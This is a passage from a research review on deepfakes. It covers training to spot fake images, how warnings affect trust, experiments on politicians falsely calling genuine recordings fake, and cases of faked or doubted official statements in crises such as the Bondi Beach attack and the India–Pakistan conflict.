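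### Lessons that tell people what to look for

DeLiema and colleagues' training on government emails taught people specific things to check, and it lowered undue mistrust. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* compared five short lessons of this kind for images. The researchers gave most of their 1,200 American participants a lesson, then asked everyone to sort 5 real images from 10 deepfakes. They then repeated the study with 600 new people. One lesson described typical flaws, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections. Another added example pictures, and a third turned those pictures into a game with points and a timer.

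The table shows the results for these three lessons. The last two columns give discernment (d′) and the lean towards "fake" (the criterion). These values are approximate because they are calculated from group averages with signal-detection formulas.

| Study and lesson | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | −0.35 |
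| First study, text | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | −0.23 |
| First study, text and pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | −0.09 |
| First study, game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | −0.24 |
| Repeat, no lesson | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 | −0.24 |
| Repeat, text | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.60 | 0.04 |
| Repeat, text and pictures | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 | −0.04 |
| Repeat, game | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 | 0.05 |

The lesson with pictures did best, raising the share of fakes that people caught by 13 percentage points in both studies. The researchers conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but the first study is too imprecise to support this. Acceptance of real images fell by 4 points in that study after the lesson with pictures, which could be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true drop of 9 points. The repeat found almost no drop after the same lesson, which is more reassuring.

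In the repeat, people who played the game caught 9 percentage points more of the fakes than people without a lesson, but accepted 8.5 points fewer of the real images, a statistically significant difference. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell real images from fakes, was barely different, so the game seems only to have made them readier to answer "fake".

Two weeks later, the gains from the first study had disappeared, but in the repeat study, people who had seen the example pictures still caught 77.5% of fakes, compared with 68.9% for those who had no lesson.

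Tips about visible flaws can also mislead. The lessons include advice to look for missing, extra or merged fingers, and social media users applied much the same test to genuine footage when they decided that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. As image generators stop making such mistakes, the tips will help people spot fewer fakes, but people who follow them will still mistake odd-looking frames of real video for fakes.

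### Less trust and more use of a trusted source

In early 2025, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung let researchers test what readers do after they learn how hard fakes are to spot. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave a quiz to 17,199 readers, nearly all subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the ones made by AI, while the others had to identify where pictures had been taken. Only 28% of answers in the AI quiz were right, compared with 88% in the location quiz.

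The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, from TikTok to the Süddeutsche itself, by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations each. Campante and colleagues put the drop at about 0.1 for all the outlets together. But over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group, and five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

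Campante and colleagues' explanation is that readers compare sources. If fakes make all sources less reliable but affect a careful newspaper less than the others, readers have more reason to use the newspaper even though they trust it slightly less. The same could happen with official messages. Someone who no longer believes videos of the prime minister on Facebook might start looking at the government's website, and a poll would record only the loss of trust.

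The newspaper had advantages that a government may lack. Nearly all the readers were paying customers, and those who took the other quiz rated their trust in the newspaper near the top of the scale. The AI quiz may also have made the newspaper look like a useful guide. People who already distrust a government could react differently. The worry also seems to fade. A February 2026 survey of 1,683 people from a different sample found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

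### From one clip in a survey to years of scam adverts

None of these experiments reproduces the experience of seeing a fake Keir Starmer every few weeks for two years. Most measured reactions within minutes of a single fake or warning. When researchers followed up a week, two weeks or a year later, the effects had usually shrunk. But scam adverts return before the effect of the last one has worn off. The second viewing deepened the damage to Pelosi, which suggests that effects can build up. Ternovski and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people who often see deepfakes will get used to them and react less to warnings.

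Surveys may also exaggerate doubt by asking about it. Tulin and colleagues cite research on the "truth default", the tendency to accept what others say without examining it. This research finds that people spontaneously question whether something is true less than 10% of the time. A question such as "Is this video a deepfake?" can by itself make people suspicious. Someone who gets a genuine text about a tax refund might never consider that it could be fake, unless years of scam texts have taught them to wonder every time.

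Survey answers can also express something other than belief. Twomey and colleagues found that some people tweeting about the war in Ukraine used "deepfake" as an all-purpose insult for information they disliked. Some participants who say that a politician's video is fake may similarly mean that they dislike the politician.

It is also hard to find a comparison group that hasn't been warned, because by late 2026 nearly everyone in a rich country has probably heard about deepfakes many times. One more warning may have little effect on them, even if the earlier ones together had a large effect. An experiment that adds a single warning would then find almost no effect, and readers could wrongly conclude that warnings are harmless.

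A study of repeated exposure would have to last for months and follow the same people. Showing thousands of people convincing scam adverts for a year would be unethical, but researchers could take fakes away instead:

1. Recruit volunteers and install software that hides scam adverts showing political leaders from a random half of them. For the other half, the software only records which adverts appear, so nobody sees a fake because of the study.
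2. Send a monthly warning about deepfakes to a random half of each group, and a notice on an unrelated subject to everyone else.
3. Every two months, ask everyone to judge a fresh mix of genuine and fake messages in a leader's name, including offers of money and safety instructions. Calculate d′ and the criterion for each kind, and ask separately about confidence in the government.
4. With an agency's cooperation, record who acts on a genuine message that the agency would have sent anyway, such as a tax reminder.
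5. Stop the filtering and the warnings after a year and test everyone again six months later.

The filter would isolate the effect of seeing adverts, and the monthly notices the effect of warnings. Comparing all four groups would show whether warnings do more harm to people who also see the adverts. The tax reminder would show whether doubt changes how people act on an official message, which none of the deepfake experiments measured.

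The study would need to be large. DeLiema and colleagues' untrained participants called about 23% of genuine messages fake. If each person judged one message, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%. They would have to recruit many more, since nearly a third of the people in the first study of image lessons did not return after two weeks. If scams cut the response to a tax reminder from 90% to 89%, detecting the difference would take about 14,700 people in each group.

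Experiments on that scale are feasible when an organisation already has a mailing list. In September 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, the National University of Singapore and the Süddeutsche Zeitung began a trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*. A tax office, which has a much longer mailing list, could run a similar trial.

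## The liar's dividend in survey experiments

Warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt a genuine recording, as Ternovski and colleagues found with the old clip of Mitt Romney. Although nobody in that experiment gained from the doubt, a politician could use such doubt to disown a damaging recording. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*.

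### Chesney and Citron's argument

Their argument has four steps:

1. Some lies assert that something happened. Others deny something that did happen, and these can be just as dangerous.
2. Deepfakes help people deny the truth in two ways. An accused person can fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because an expert may expose it. Or the accused can simply say that the genuine recording is fake.
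3. The more the public knows about convincing fakes, the more believable that claim becomes, because people who know that video can lie are ready to doubt any video.
4. The liar's gain therefore grows with every success in teaching people about deepfakes.

Chesney and Citron expected liars to benefit from existing distrust of the news and from people's habit of accepting whatever suits them. They also thought authoritarian leaders would benefit most, because the most prominent voices gain power once truth becomes a matter of opinion.

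The argument depends on the third step, a psychological prediction that researchers can test. If it is correct, every regulator's notice about scam adverts showing a prime minister's face also makes it a little easier for that prime minister to disown a genuine recording.

People accused of wrongdoing have already claimed, in court and in politics, that the evidence against them is or might be fake. Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, mention Guy Reffitt, whom US prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021, and whose lawyer said the evidence was deepfaked. Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars might be deepfakes. In 2023 an Indian politician dismissed embarrassing audio as AI-made, although research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic.

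Goldstein and Lohn point out that a campaign worker or an anonymous account can claim that a recording is fake on an accused candidate's behalf. If someone then proves that the recording is genuine, the candidate has not lied, though a proxy's denial also gets less attention. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* notes that supporters may even make the claim unprompted, because the evidence contradicts their view of the world.

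### Two ways a false claim could pay

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported the first experiments on whether the claim works. They expected it to work in two ways.

One route, informational uncertainty, affects people who want to know the truth but can't find a source they trust. When images showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen fake photos and that people should be patient. Listeners who no longer know what happened may judge the government less harshly than if they were sure.

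The other route, oppositional rallying, affects people who already support the politician and want a reason to keep doing so. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, gave his supporters an enemy to blame when he called tapes of him insulting women and Black people "phony" and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

The two routes should work best on different groups. A claim that stresses uncertainty should be most effective with independents, while one that blames opponents should be most effective with the politician's own party and might annoy the other party.

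### Five experiments with 15,287 Americans

Schiff and colleagues used real episodes in which two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin, had said something offensive or embarrassing. None of the four held office or was running for it, so the experiments were unlikely to affect an election.

Each participant learned of one episode from a video clip of about ten seconds or its transcript. Some participants then saw a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. After a video, the response called the clip a deepfake. After a text, it called the story false and misleading rather than "fake news", because that phrase had proved divisive in a pilot study. The comparison group saw no response.

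Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would support the politician, defend him against critics, vote for him and donate to him. The table shows how much the false claim raised the combined score, in standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| How people learned of the scandal | Politician's alternative | Claim that stressed uncertainty | Claim that blamed opponents |
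|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | Silence | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Silence | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | Silence | No clear effect | +0.14 |
| Text, October 2021 | Apology | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Text, October 2021 | Plain denial | +0.06, could be chance | Not tested |

The false claim helped the politician when people had only read about the scandal. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read it with either false claim.

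Much of that change was a move from opposition to neutrality. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* breaks down the answers by party. In November 2022, among people who had read a transcript, the claim that stressed uncertainty changed opinions as follows.

| Respondent | Opposed, after silence | Opposed, after the claim | Supportive, after silence | Supportive, after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
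| Same party as the politician | 33% | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| Independent | 58% | 46% | 11% | 13% |
| Other party | 87% | 82% | 3% | 6% |

Independents became less hostile to the politician but hardly more supportive. Members of his own party did return to supporting him, as one would expect if they wanted an excuse to do so.

The predictions about who would respond to which claim mostly failed. The claim that stressed uncertainty did not work better on independents than on the politician's own party. The claim that blamed opponents moved the politician's own party most, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it also moved the other party by 0.17, with no sign of a backlash. Both claims may be the same denial in different words.

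### Whether the word "fake" adds anything

Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, so the most important comparison for Chesney and Citron's argument is between a claim of misinformation and a plain denial. In the October 2021 experiment, people who read a plain denial, which did not allege misinformation, were slightly more supportive of the politician than people who read an apology, but the difference could easily have been chance. People who read a claim of misinformation were clearly more supportive than those who read the apology, but not clearly more supportive than those who read the plain denial. The difference between the last two groups was 0.06, and one that large would appear by chance about one time in six.

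Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may work better now that people are unsure what to believe. Their experiment couldn't detect this because all the participants lived in the same information environment. None of the five experiments varied how much participants knew about deepfakes, which would be necessary to test Chesney and Citron's third step.

The limited indirect evidence is mixed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, and over the same period the claim that blamed opponents began to work against video, which fits the prediction. But the later survey also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling runs high, and recruited people through a different company. Contrary to the prediction, people from the other party who knew less about deepfakes were more easily swayed by this claim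 than those who knew more.

### What the claim did to belief

A politician who falsely calls a true story fake could gain support without changing what people think happened. In their first experiments to measure belief in the story, Schiff and colleagues found no clear effect on it. They suspected that the statement "I believe the story about the politician" was ambiguous, so in the last experiment they quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it.

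With that question, 44% of people who had seen no response believed the politician had said it, compared with 36% of those who saw the false claim that stressed uncertainty and 35% of those who saw the one that blamed opponents. The uncertainty claim lowered belief by eight points, of which nearly five went to the middle of the scale and about three to disbelief.

In the earlier data, though, people in the second experiment who accepted the politician's claim that the story was false were no less likely to say they believed the story. One possible explanation is that some people answer such questions to show whose side they are on. Uncertainty was also already widespread. Among participants who had read the uncertainty claim, 81% of those who accepted it and 74% of those who rejected it agreed that "it's hard to know what's true these days".

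### Trust in the media and fact-checks

Schiff and colleagues expected false claims to lower trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no response said they trusted the media, so trust may have been too low to fall much further. The response to one false claim in a survey is also weak evidence of how people respond to years of them.

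Compared with an apology, the false claim lowered trust in the media by 0.12 standard deviations, and the plain denial lowered it by 0.09. An apology confirms that the journalists were right, so it may have raised trust while the denials left it unchanged. The trust questions covered only news organisations, so the experiments don't show whether people trusted the government or would believe its next announcement.

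In the second experiment, some participants read the politician's claim followed by a statement, attributed to a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that there was evidence the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and with the fact-check the gain disappeared (−0.01). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 0.08 gain was barely distinguishable from chance.

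Real fact-checkers also work under worse conditions. The politician can answer back, and few people may look for a correction, since fewer than 2% of participants clicked on links to advice about spotting fakes. Fact-checkers also need proof that a clip is authentic. Goldstein and Lohn point out that a detector's failure to flag it is not proof, since detectors miss some fakes. Many witnesses can confirm a remark made on a debate stage, but there may be no one willing to confirm a remark that one person recorded in a private room.

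### A German experiment with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that the claim fails against video. In early 2024 they recruited people through German-language social media and a platform where people fill in each other's surveys. After removing careless respondents, they had 182 people, mostly students, with an average age of 30.

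Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring and pausing while speaking. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read one of two statements made up by the researchers, in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

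Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, that gap is about one standard deviation. Schiff and colleagues, using text, found an advantage over an apology about a tenth as large.

Participants also rated whether someone had manipulated the video, from 1 (no) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (yes). The deepfake claim raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan's clip and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey's, so the average viewer was undecided about Comey's genuine video after his false claim. People who had read Phelan's apology were also undecided on average, even though an apology accepts that the footage is real. Slurred speech may look odd enough to seem manipulated, or the question, which came with a definition of deepfakes, may have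 made people suspect one.

Average trust in the media hardly differed between the two groups. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted the media before they saw the video. The experiment had only 182 participants, so it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. It might have missed a loss of trust as large as the one Schiff and colleagues found in their comparison with an apology.

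### Why the results for video differ

The comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. For video, Schiff and colleagues compared the false claim only with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology. A politician who apologises for seeming drunk in parliament admits to something that bears directly on competence and reliability, which participants then rated. The apology could therefore have lowered the ratings even if the deepfake claim did not raise them.

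Grohmann and colleagues' analysis fits this reading. They estimated that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings arose because the claim made people think the video was fake. Most of the gap must have another source, and an obvious candidate is that confessing lowers a politician's ratings. They agree that future studies should include a politician who says nothing.

Apologizing doesn't always lose a politician so much support. In Schiff and colleagues' text experiments, claiming uncertainty raised support by less when compared with an apology (0.10) than with silence (0.17), although the two comparisons used different participants. Voters may forgive a politician who apologizes for an offensive remark more readily than one who admits to being drunk at work, so the effect probably depends on the kind of scandal as well as the comparison.

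Familiarity with the clips may also have mattered. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the American experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to judge information as more accurate when they have come across it before. Few Germans, by contrast, would have seen a speech by a state representative from Connecticut.

The difference in samples is harder to interpret. The German participants had no party loyalty to these politicians and could not vote for them. In the American experiments, the false claim worked best on a politician's own party, so their lack of loyalty should have made the German effect smaller. But young people who spend much of their time online may find it easier to imagine that a video is fake.

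The American video experiments were run in February 2021 and November 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake, and the German one in early 2024. Claiming that a real video is fake has become more plausible since then, so these results may understate how well that excuse would work in late 2026. But a real clip of offensive words may still be harder to disown than one of slurred speech, since anyone can make a sober speaker sound drunk by slowing down a recording.

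No direct replication using a politician's own denial seems to have followed. The closest recent evidence comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, which also showed people genuine videos after falsely telling them the videos were deepfakes. When an actor playing a local official admitted taking a bribe, the false label lowered viewers' average rating of his guilt from 2.18 to 1.29 on a scale from −3 to +3, in groups of fewer than 40 people. When an actor playing a vegan influencer admitted eating meat, the rating fell only from 2.00 to 1.56, which could be due to chance, and the label hardly changed whether people thought the video was fake. A label that seems to come from a neutral source should be more persuasive than a denial from the accused, so these mixed results suggest that genuine video is still somewhat convincing.

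### A denial that failed in Sudan

In a real case from July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording was an AI fake. In it, he and others expressed embarrassing views about the 2018 revolution and leading political figures. Ardol posted what he called a joint public statement on X, in his own name and that of another man on the recording, saying that rivals had made the audio with AI from publicly available voice samples. He added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even that of the dead, alluding to a rumour that Hemedti, the leader of one side in Sudan's civil war, had died and that recent footage of him was fake. Investigations found that Ardol's recording was authentic.

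*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* examined 105 of the most-liked comments under his statement. About 91% distrusted what he said, and only about 2% accepted it. The most common reason commenters gave (35% of reasons) was that the recording was too complex for AI, with overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others told him to stand by his words or said that his reputation made the denial worthless. About 5% of the reasons were that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake, and one commenter wrote that someone with status or influence might have had such an excuse.

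This looks very different from the American surveys, in which even supporters of the other party softened a little. But people who comment on a politician's post are not a representative sample of the public, and the most-liked comments reflect what the crowd already thinks. The study also left out comments with profanity. It had no comparison group, so Ardol might have fared even worse if he had kept quiet. He also faced difficulties that a survey removes, because his listeners already knew him, could read each other's arguments, and had the whole recording to examine.

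### What scams add to the excuse

A prime minister whose face has appeared in hundreds of scam adverts could answer Ardol's last group of critics. If a damaging genuine recording came out, he could cite the regulators, police and fact-checkers who have confirmed that people make fakes of him. In the formal model of the liar's dividend, a voter who knows about the adverts starts out assuming that a higher share of recordings are fake, and so has more reason to accept his denial.

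Goldstein and Lohn list what a would-be liar has to weigh: whether anyone can prove the recording is real, how capable the public thinks AI is, how much people trust each source, and how bad the backlash would be if the lie came out. Scams might change at least two of these. They show people that AI can imitate this particular leader, and they give the leader a record of truthful denials, which could make a later false one more believable. Goldstein and Lohn make a similar point about news outlets, whose errors in handling actual fakes can lend credibility to later false claims about their genuine reporting.

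Politicians could most plausibly blame scammers for a genuine recording when it looks like a scam. The excuse would be less convincing for a racist remark, which scammers have little reason to fake. Suppose a minister really did ask a businessman for a secret loan on a video call. After the fabricated meeting in Singapore, the minister could say the caller was another impostor, and the businessman would also seem to have been scammed.

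Repeated denials could also lose their effect. Grohmann and colleagues ask whether people eventually stop believing a politician who keeps making them, but nobody has measured this. If a leader were caught lying about one recording, the public might also doubt his truthful warnings that an investment advert is fake, which would help the scammers.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether knowing about scams makes the excuse more effective. A version of Schiff and colleagues' design could test this by having half the participants first read a true report about scam adverts that used the politician's face. If the report increased the excuse's effect by 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

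### Honest officials

An official who truthfully says that a scam advert is fake is also denying a recording, and people may not believe the denial. Schiff and colleagues warn that if denials have little effect against video, politicians who rebut actual deepfakes may not benefit from them either. Their experiments did not test this, because all the recordings were genuine.

When an official makes a true statement on video and the public takes it for a fake, the problem differs from the liar's dividend. The liar's dividend requires someone who benefits from the doubt and encourages it, whereas here the doubt harms the official and can arise without anyone encouraging it. The two may share some causes, since people who have heard a lot about deepfakes could be more willing both to accept a false excuse and to reject a true announcement. But evidence that politicians can talk their way out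 of a scandal does not show that people ignore genuine instructions.

In one respect the two even have opposite effects. Participants who forgave a politician after a false denial had given some weight to the politician's word despite a true report. Grohmann and colleagues explain their result as the truth default applied to the politician's statement. People who believed nothing that officials said would doubt genuine announcements more, but they would also give liars a smaller dividend. Ardol gained almost nothing from commenters who already distrusted him.

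## Faked and doubted official statements in crises

Mistaking a genuine clip of a minister for a deepfake is harmless in a survey, but during a war or after an attack it could lead someone to ignore an instruction. Believing a fake could lead them to obey an impostor. Reports from real emergencies describe many faked statements and several genuine ones that people rejected, but they rarely show what anyone did as a result.

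### Three faked officials after the Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, Sajid Akram and his son Naveed, opened fire on a Hanukkah event in a park at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed at least 15 people. Ministers soon confirmed that the son was an Australian-born citizen but did not give the father's nationality. Social media users argued over whether the family came from India or Pakistan, and within a week videos seemed to show senior officials answering the question.

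| Official | What the fake announced | How someone made it | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Minns, premier of New South Wales | An attacker was Indian, and India had offered its help | New audio over a real press conference of 14 December | Over 340,000 views of one X post |
| Anthony Albanese, prime minister | Naveed Akram was Pakistani, and Australia was suspending visa services for Pakistanis | Video generated from a press photo of August 2022 | No figure published |
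| Krissy Barrett, federal police commissioner | Police had arrested four Indians | New audio and altered lips on a real press conference of 18 December | Over 46,000 views of one X post |

Fact-checkers at Australia's national news agency exposed all three fakes by finding the original material. Wise (2025), in *Manipulated video spreads confusion about Bondi Beach gunmen*, matched the Minns video to a television news clip in which the same police officer's arm enters the picture after 28 seconds. Atkinson (2025), in *AI video falsely links Bondi Beach gunmen to Pakistan*, used a reverse image search to find the source photo for the Albanese video, which has the same tie, hand gesture and flags. Elmas (2025), in *AI used to put words into the mouth of police chief*, compared the Barrett video with the full recording and the official transcript, neither of which mentions arrests of Indians.

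The Albanese video was crude, with a voice that was too fast and did not sound like his. The other two were harder to reject on sight because almost everything in them was real. The Barrett clip showed the commissioner at an actual press conference, with the government's antisemitism envoy beside her and the Guardian's watermark on the picture. Only her words and mouth movements were false, so the clip had most of the official signs a careful viewer would look for.

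The fake Minns video also turned out to be partly right. A day after it appeared, news organisations reported that Indian police had confirmed Sajid Akram was an Indian national. People who had believed the video were right about the father's nationality but wrong that the premier had announced it. The confirmation may even have made the video look genuine in hindsight, so checking whether a statement is true can't always show whether an official made it.

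The corrections took one to several days. Wise published the check of the Minns video the day after the video was posted on X. Digiteye India, a fact-checking site, dates the Barrett post with 46,000 views to 20 December, and Elmas's check came out on 23 December, so people had at least three days to share the post before then.

### The police reply and what people did

The Australian Federal Police responded briefly to the Barrett video in *AFP statement about fake social media posts*. The statement said that posts had used AI to change the commissioner's comments, that the force publishes all her statements on its website, and that people should look for information on official websites.

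The promise to publish everything is the useful part, because it lets anyone test a clip by looking for the statement on the site instead of studying lips or voices. The test works only if the force posts new statements quickly, since a real announcement would fail it until it was posted. People also have to leave the app where they saw the video, and earlier research on the truth default suggests that most would never think to.

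The police also referred specifically to Barrett's comments instead of warning about deepfakes in general. In tests by Ternovski and colleagues, general warnings made people doubt genuine videos as well as fakes. A narrower warning might do less of this harm, but nobody has tested the wording the police used.

None of the fact-checks reports that anyone did more than watch and share the videos. The Albanese fake could have led a Pakistani student to cancel a flight, but there is no account of that happening. Many of the people sharing the Barrett fake were in Pakistan, so far fewer Australians may have seen it than the view counts suggest. The fact-checks also don't describe anyone dismissing a genuine statement by any of the three officials as AI-generated.

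Emergency managers still took the episode seriously. Ryan (2026), in *Disaster disinformation is bulldozing the community trust we rely on*, argues in an Australian emergency-management journal that the Barrett video brought disinformation into emergency management and that agencies are not ready for it. Her evidence of physical harm comes from the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, which killed nearly 500 people. WhatsApp messages claimed that a dam was about to burst, and families who had no need to flee clogged the roads. False reports of road closures also slowed rescuers. These events show that people act on false emergency information, but Ryan does not say that the Kerala rumours were sent in any official's name.

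### Zelensky's surrender and the tweets about it

In the months before the Russian invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might produce a deepfake of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. Hackers posted one on a news site in mid-March 2022, and Zelensky denied it himself. Twomey and colleagues found 36 tweets that treated the fake as expected, and 109 that assessed the technical quality of deepfakes, often to mock it. They report no cases of anyone obeying the fake, though they think a more realistic one could have done more harm. Nobody has established who was behind the hack.

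The advance warning and the poor quality of the video both worked against the fake, but one case cannot show which mattered more. The warnings may also have made people too quick to call footage fake. In the tweets, users wrongly called genuine or miscaptioned footage fake 60 times and correctly identified deepfakes 11 times.

Twitter theories about deepfaked world leaders focused mainly on a genuine video of Vladimir Putin in which his hand seems to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the video file caused the effect, but users took it as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding and that a deepfake had replaced him. Some tabloids reported the rumour, and other users then cited the tabloids as evidence. In all, 155 tweets involved theories about deepfaked world leaders, and 85 expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war.

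The ratio of 60 to 11 doesn't mean that the public was wrong more often than right. The researchers searched for tweets that contained "deepfake" together with Zelensky, Ukraine or Putin, so the data left out people who simply watched a real speech and believed it. After they removed news links, duplicates and other unsuitable posts, 1,231 of the 4,869 tweets remained. They also excluded tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, the languages of the people who might have had to act on a president's words. The study is good evidence that people sometimes wrongly distrust genuine videos of leaders in wartime, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

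In June 2022, during the same war, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they believed to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until strange questions gave the caller away. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility. Twomey and colleagues think the calls probably used clips from an old interview or lip-syncing, and early reports that called them deepfakes may have made the technology look more capable than it was.

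### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India launched missile strikes on Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire three days later. On 8 May a video appeared to show Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman for Pakistan's armed forces, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the footage to a December 2024 press conference, where the same journalists sat in the same seats, and found that the audio was probably synthetic.

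In this case, journalists acted on a fake official statement. The television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video as Pakistan's confirmation, and the Times of India, the Statesman and the Free Press Journal ran articles saying Pakistan had admitted losing two fighter jets. All four later took down or rewrote their reports. In Pakistan, the Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) rebutted the video. Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025) cited the forensic expert Hany Farid, who confirmed that it was fake.

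The most popular copy of the fake Chaudhry video on X had 824,800 views by 14 May, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a London research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Neither of the two most popular copies carried a Community Note, a correction that X users write for misleading posts. A fake of Donald Trump threatening Pakistan, posted a week earlier, got one within a day. ISD suggests that the difference may reflect Chaudhry's lower profile. If so, the public is least protected against fakes of spokespeople and local commanders, who deliver much of the practical information in an emergency.

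A false story can also spread through a real official account. A claim that India had destroyed the port of Karachi received two million views, and at least ten Indian news channels repeated it. On 9 May the port's account on X announced heavy damage from an Indian strike. The port blamed a hacker. Anyone who followed the standard advice to check the official source would have found the false story confirmed there. The Zelensky fake used a similar method, as did a fake announcement of martial law by Putin that hackers broadcast in Russian border regions in 2023. Beaty (2025) mentions the Putin broadcast in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications* but doesn't say how many people heard it.

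Official accounts sometimes post misleading content without being hacked. On 8 May a Pakistani government account threatened India in a video that included a clip from a computer game. The video had 2.4 million views, and the Community Note appeared more than 20 hours later. Someone who trusts that account less afterwards doubts the government's honesty, not whether the government sent the message.

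*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) describes two more forgeries in the name of the Pakistani state. One was an AI video of the prime minister conceding defeat. The other was a government letter that circulated after the ceasefire and seemed to confirm a radiation leak. Khan and colleagues found near-identical posts about the supposed emergency on several accounts at around midnight on 12 May, which suggests that the accounts coordinated. They do not show that anyone fled or sought medical help because of the letter.

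The most alarming story from the conflict is also the least well supported. *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, a July 2025 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, says that a fake audio message of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread after India struck an airbase on 10 May. Beaty repeated the story in September. Neither article names the commander, links to the recording, or says how many people heard it or who debunked it. ISD's review of false claims on X from 6 to 11 May does not include it. The audio may have existed, but without a recording or a fact-check it is unconfirmed.

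### Gabon's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke on 24 October 2018 while abroad. His government said little for weeks, and the vice-president did not announce the stroke until 9 December. On 31 December the government released a New Year's address that Bongo had recorded in Morocco, his first since the stroke, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019).

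Bongo's face looked stiff, and his eyes did not seem to move in time with his jaw. Critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual number. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against him, called the video a deepfake. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), Farid thought something was wrong with the video and the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was not a deepfake, but neither was certain. The activist Marc Ona Essangui, also a critic of the government, believed that the man was Bongo and that a stroke explained his appearance. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* says that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake and attributes Bongo's appearance to illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery.

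The video is therefore probably genuine, though this has not been proven. It became famous because of the attempted coup that followed. On 7 January 2019 soldiers took over state radio, but the coup failed within hours and two of the soldiers died. Many people who retell the story suggest that belief in a deepfake set off the attempt.

According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), the soldiers' leader said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. Someone might conclude that from a genuine video of a very sick man, so the remark doesn't support the claim that the soldiers thought the video was computer-generated. Internet Without Borders, a digital-rights group, calls the video one of the triggers of the coup attempt in *Gabon* (2019). That is plausible, but the video could have been a trigger even if all the soldiers thought it was real.

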